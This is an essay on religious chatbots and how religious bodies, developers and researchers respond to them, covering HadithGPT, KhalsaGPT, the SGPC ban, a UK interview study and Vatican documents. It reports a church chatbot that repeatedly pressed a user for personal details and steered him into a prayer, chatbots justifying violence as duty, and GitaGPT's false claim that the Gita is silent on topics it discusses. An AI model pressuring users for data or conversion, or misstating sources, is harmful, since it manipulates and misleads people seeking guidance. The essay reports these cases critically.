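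A religious body that doesn't own a chatbot can impose only a prohibition, and only on followers who accept its authority. Nahdlatul Ulama, Indonesia's most prominent Islamic organisation, forbids asking AI for fatwas, but this doesn't oblige companies to stop their chatbots from answering. A prohibition can even create a market, as the Skver ban did for Kosher.Chat. Catholic Answers, by contrast, could change its Father Justin character from a priest to a layman almost at once because it owned the chatbot.

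Developers often make corrections informally. The National's *Religious GPT* (2023) reports that Ali Zahid Raja, who built the chatbot Islam & AI in Pakistan, had friends ask it controversial questions so he could fix the answers. Vineet described a blunter rule for GitaGPT: if a question was irrelevant or controversial, the chatbot told users that the Gita did not mention it. That is a fair reply to a question about Narendra Modi, but it would be false for questions about killing or caste, which the Gita discusses, and it would hide the disagreement among the Gita's readers.

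Ahmad cites a proposal that a chatbot may be acceptable in Islamic law if it is transparent and avoids authoritative rulings. A chatbot could meet both conditions and still describe only one school of law, depending on what counts as transparent.

### HadithGPT and QuranGPT

Fardeem Munir, a developer in the United States, started HadithGPT in February 2023. He intended it to help people draw inspiration from Muhammad's life, and it once had 100,000 users in a month. Then people began to ask detailed questions about Islamic law, and Munir shut the chatbot down. He told The National that AI couldn't answer such questions and that "even if it did, it wouldn't be a valid answer".

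By July 2023 Munir had relaunched HadithGPT with what he called "more guard rails" and a disclaimer advising users to consult real Islamic scholars. He didn't say what the guard rails were, so it isn't clear whether the new version refused legal questions or only added a warning to its answers.

The journalist Johana Bhuiyan gives more weight to outside pressure. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Social Justice Webinar*, she recalled that Muslims immediately objected to HadithGPT. They said that it went against Islam's scholarly tradition, that hadith alone couldn't answer many of the questions people might ask, and that chatbots are inaccurate. She said the makers then shut it down at once. The two accounts are compatible, since Munir may have agreed with his critics. Bhuiyan doesn't say who the critics were or whether any were scholars.

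Better models and more checking would reduce the inaccuracy, and a larger corpus would address much of the complaint about relying on hadith. For example, a chatbot that has only hadith to draw on could quote the report about the Negus to the woman in Leeds without mentioning that the schools disagree about it. But no change to the software would satisfy someone who thinks a legal answer has to come from a qualified person. Munir's remark about validity suggests that he shared this view. A developer who adds a disclaimer accepts this objection but doesn't resolve it.

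Raihan Khan, a 20-year-old student in Kolkata, came under similar pressure the month after HadithGPT appeared. His QuranGPT handled more than 60,000 searches from 73 countries in its first 36 hours. Scientific American's *God Chatbots Offer Spiritual Insights on Demand* reports that he woke to find that the traffic had crashed it and that some comments were threats. He considered taking it offline but, unlike Munir, decided against it. Khan calls such tools a starting point and thinks users are responsible for verifying what they read. Neither account mentions a religious institution with the power to overrule the developer's decision.

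### KhalsaGPT and the Sikh ban

Sikhs revere their scripture, the Guru Granth Sahib, as a living Guru, the successor to ten human Gurus. A chatbot that misquotes it or explains it wrongly therefore causes particular offence. KhalsaGPT, which appeared in 2023, gave text answers to general questions about Sikhism.

KhalsaGPT's makers, who are Sikhs, later stopped "active work" on it. In a statement that Asia Times quotes in part, a spokesperson attributes the decision to growing concern about the limits of such systems, including "inaccurate or inappropriate answers on sensitive religious matters". The company had sold no accounts, credits or new access for about two years. The spokesperson adds that KhalsaGPT doesn't replace the scripture, Sikh scholars or any recognised Sikh authority, and that the company would revive it only after careful review and with guidance from Sikh institutions.

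The published excerpts don't identify any answer that went wrong. The withdrawal may be incomplete, since the statement says the website could still be online.

The Shiromani Gurdwara Parbandhak Committee (SGPC), an elected body that runs Sikh places of worship in Punjab, has banned some uses of AI. In *Resilience, Religion and Robots*, a Coventry University study, Fenton and Shannahan (2026) describe a complete worldwide ban on using generative AI "to depict Sikh gurus or sacred texts". Their later article, which Asia Times republished, describes a ban on generative AI "depicting the Sikh gurus and scriptures". Both descriptions are paraphrases, and neither includes the text of the order, its date or any penalty.

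Fenton and Shannahan find it surprising that KhalsaGPT existed despite the ban, but it is unclear whether the ban covered it. "Depict" most naturally refers to images, video and perhaps imitated voices, and KhalsaGPT produced only text. Whether explaining a verse counts as depicting scripture would depend on the order's exact words. The spokesperson said that the company fully respects the SGPC and never intended to disobey a Sikh directive, but did not say that it had disobeyed one. The spokesperson gave the risk of wrong answers, not the ban, as the reason for stopping.

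The SGPC claims worldwide authority, but its legal powers come from Indian law and cover gurdwaras in and around Punjab. A developer in Britain or California who complied would therefore do so out of respect for the institution. KhalsaGPT's makers evidently had that respect, but a company with no Sikh staff might not.

A ban on depictions would also do little about disputed interpretations. Sikhs disagree about eating meat, for example. The SGPC's code of conduct forbids meat from ritual slaughter, while some Sikh groups require a fully vegetarian diet. A text-only chatbot could state either rule as the Sikh position without depicting anyone.

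### Interviews with 28 religious leaders

Fenton, a security researcher, and Shannahan, a political theologian and Methodist minister, interviewed 28 people in the United Kingdom for a project that ran from mid-2025 to early 2026. The interviewees came from Christianity, Islam, Hinduism, Buddhism, Judaism and Sikhism. The researchers found them through their professional networks and by searching for contacts at bodies such as the Muslim Council of Britain and Churches Together in Britain and Ireland. Each interview took about an hour over Microsoft Teams. Two researchers then read the 1,272 pages of transcripts independently, marked the themes and compared results.

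The paper defined a leader as anyone with a role in a religious organisation, including a Catholic bishop, a rabbi in training, university chaplains and policy advisers.

Most interviewees accepted AI for low-risk office work such as minutes, letters and posters. A Hindu priest also used it to calculate horoscopes and teach Vedic chants, and a Buddhist leader thought it useful for newcomers because the centre didn't always have a teacher. Leaders disagreed about using AI for sermons and prayers. Some had used it to research or draft them, and one evangelical suggested that many ministers should use ChatGPT more because their preaching was "not particularly good", but others wanted worship to remain a human activity.

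Nearly all of the leaders would not accept a machine that takes the place of a priest, teacher or companion. A Methodist leader feared what could happen if AI spoke "in the name of God" and misapplied a genuine text. A Muslim leader said many in his congregation repeat what ChatGPT tells them without checking, and that he knew of people who had received fake Quranic verses from it.

There were exceptions. One imam rejected robot imams but would consider, case by case, letting AI teach in a remote village where nobody could read the Quran. A Hindu priest described a mechanical elephant that blessed worshippers at a festival for the god Ganesha, and he judged it by the good it did them. A Quaker expected some Quakers to accept that a machine had a spiritual life if it could really explore spiritual questions as people do.

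Fenton and Shannahan come closest to the problem of disputed interpretation when they coin the term "generative syncretism" for replies that combine or misrepresent different strands of a religion and so mislead the user about its principles. A chatbot that combined the Hanafi rule on touching with the Shafi'i rule on bleeding would be an example. Their report has no term for a chatbot that accurately repeats one school's view as though it were the whole religion's, though that fault is harder for a layperson to notice.

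The leaders' requests were mostly about AI in general. An imam wanted labels on AI-generated images and videos, and a Church of England chaplain wanted people to declare how they had used AI in a text. Many wanted religious communities to have a say in regulation. Simon Cross, who advises the Church of England on AI, preferred principles to detailed rules because "the right solution is always contextual". Fenton and Shannahan recommend that an interfaith working group write practical guidelines and that companies reward models for admitting that they don't know an answer. They do not recommend that a religious chatbot name the school it follows or report that authorities disagree.

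### What the researchers saw in the chatbots

Fenton and Shannahan also tried several religious chatbots. Their Open Forum article *Godbots* (2026) opens with Apostle Stephen, a chatbot from the Redeemed Christian Church of God, a Pentecostal church founded in Nigeria. Fenton asked about the church's congregations in Coventry. The chatbot prompted him for his name, email address and phone number, and did so again after he declined. It then led him through a prayer of salvation and prompted him for his details once more. The church's interest in recruiting members had affected how the chatbot answered a simple question about locations.

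The researchers report that Hindu chatbots sometimes justified violence as "your duty". They don't name the products, print the questions or say how often it happened, so their report isn't a proper repeat of the 2023 tests, but it suggests that such answers had not disappeared.

Magisterium AI has been presented as a possible example of how to build a religious chatbot well. It has some good features, including prompts that direct users to a human priest where necessary. But the case for its accuracy rests largely on an interview with its founder, Sanders, and includes no test on a question that divides Catholics. Its answer to Zagano about women deacons is another reason for caution.

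Their sample can show the range of opinion among informed leaders, but not how common each opinion is. The researchers deliberately approached people who already knew something about AI, and most of the 28 were Christians, so each of the other religions had few interviewees. They acknowledge that ordinary believers may know less and think differently. Many interviewees also predicted that chatbots would isolate people and damage communities. These predictions deserve attention from people who do pastoral work, but they don't show that this has happened.

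According to the article, the researchers could find only two official interventions, the SGPC's ban and the Vatican's *Rome Call* of 2020, an appeal for ethical AI. Egypt's Dar Al-Ifta had ruled on AI and the Quran five months before the article appeared, so the researchers evidently missed some.

### Two Vatican documents

*Antiqua et Nova*, which two Vatican departments issued in January 2025 with Pope Francis's approval, is mostly about AI in general, including its effects on work, education, medicine and war. It distinguishes human intelligence, which belongs to a whole living person, from a machine's ability to perform tasks. It holds people responsible for how they use the machine.

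Two passages bear more directly on religious chatbots. One says that nobody should misrepresent AI as a person. The other warns people who turn to AI for meaning that it may be a more seductive idol than those in the Bible because, unlike them, it at least appears to speak. Both warnings apply more strongly to a chatbot that plays Jesus than to a search tool with footnotes. Neither passage addresses what the maker of a Catholic chatbot should do when Catholics disagree.

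Pope Leo XIV addressed AI in a more authoritative kind of document, his first encyclical, from 2026. In the passages that Open Forum quotes, he calls for "disarming" AI and preventing it from "dominating humanity". He also writes that AI is never neutral but "takes on the characteristics of those who devise, finance, regulate and use it". These statements are about AI in general, but the one on neutrality describes religious chatbots well. Vineet's choice of Prabhupada's translation and Longbeard's choice of documents affected the answers users received, and an official Vatican chatbot would also reflect its makers' choices.

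Church law offers a more specific remedy. Under canon 216, no undertaking may call itself Catholic without the consent of the competent Church authority. A bishop could therefore object to the name of a chatbot that misrepresented Catholic teaching. He couldn't make an independent company change its software, but losing the name would matter for a product marketed as Catholic.

### Trust, faith and the reasons people ask

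Fenton and Shannahan acknowledge that there are no official statistics on how many people seek spiritual guidance from chatbots, although they think the number is rising. Download figures and search counts can't establish the number, because someone may try QuranGPT out of curiosity and ignore the answer.

In *God(bots) and Authority*, Davis, Cotter and colleagues (2025) examine how developers try to make religious chatbots seem trustworthy. They searched the web and two app stores using 32 religious and spiritual keywords, and planned to study twelve of the chatbots closely. Their preliminary results sort the chatbots into three loose categories that can overlap: assistants, which developers present as tools; avatars, which embody a religious figure; and "angels", which supposedly have access to higher knowledge. The study concerns what developers claim and doesn't measure whether users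 believe them.

Davis and colleagues distinguish trust from faith. Trust is an attitude that someone or something will help a person reach a goal when that person is uncertain and vulnerable. Faith is a deeper confidence that is central to how the person sees the world and isn't easily shaken. A visible error or a clear disclaimer may be enough to make users careful if they only trust a chatbot, but a correction may come too late to change the minds of any who have faith in it. Nobody knows how many users of religious chatbots have trust and how many have faith, and the numbers could differ between a plain question-and-answer tool and one that speaks as Krishna.

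The evidence about why people ask is better. The Bangladeshi man who valued asking without social judgement and the grieving family in Chennai had reasons that a warning about hallucinations doesn't address. Raja told The National that the most common questions to Islam & AI were about loneliness and depression. Bhuiyan, a practising Muslim, admitted looking up online how to perform a prayer she had not said for a long time. People can be embarrassed to ask a cleric something they think they should already know.

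Josh Franklin, a rabbi on Long Island who once wrote a sermon with ChatGPT, wasn't worried by this. He told the Council on Foreign Relations webinar that people come to synagogue for community, and that he hoped they would go to ChatGPT or Google for information. But when he had asked ChatGPT for Jewish texts on forgiveness, it gave him the parable of the prodigal son, which comes from the Gospels. Its reply acknowledged the mistake when he pointed it out, but a user who didn't know the parable would have had no reason to object.

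Such mistakes may become rarer. In Hyphen's *AI has 'revolutionised' Islamic learning. Is it coming for scholars next?* (2025), a representative of Al Balagh Academy, an Islamic teaching organisation, said that tools such as ChatGPT had made errors up to 50% of the time when the academy asked them to interpret the Quran and classical texts. Shoaib Malik, who lectures on science and religion at the University of Edinburgh, considers invented answers a temporary problem and expects people to take AI's insights as seriously as those of scholars. Greater accuracy would remove many of the errors that leaders complain about, but users would also be less likely to suspect that an accurate answer is only one school's view.

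Religious leaders benefit when people consult them, so their objections to chatbots need some scrutiny. But they are right that the people with the least access to a teacher are often the least able to check a chatbot's answer. A Muslim academic in the Coventry study said that years of training usually let them notice when AI had gone wrong. The newcomer at the Buddhist centre doesn't have that training, and advice to ask a teacher doesn't help on days when no teacher is there.

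Withdrawing a chatbot protects such users only if they stop asking chatbots. KhalsaGPT's makers were at least willing to listen to a Sikh institution, but a Sikh who can no longer use KhalsaGPT can ask the same question of ChatGPT, whose makers are not accountable to any Sikh institution.
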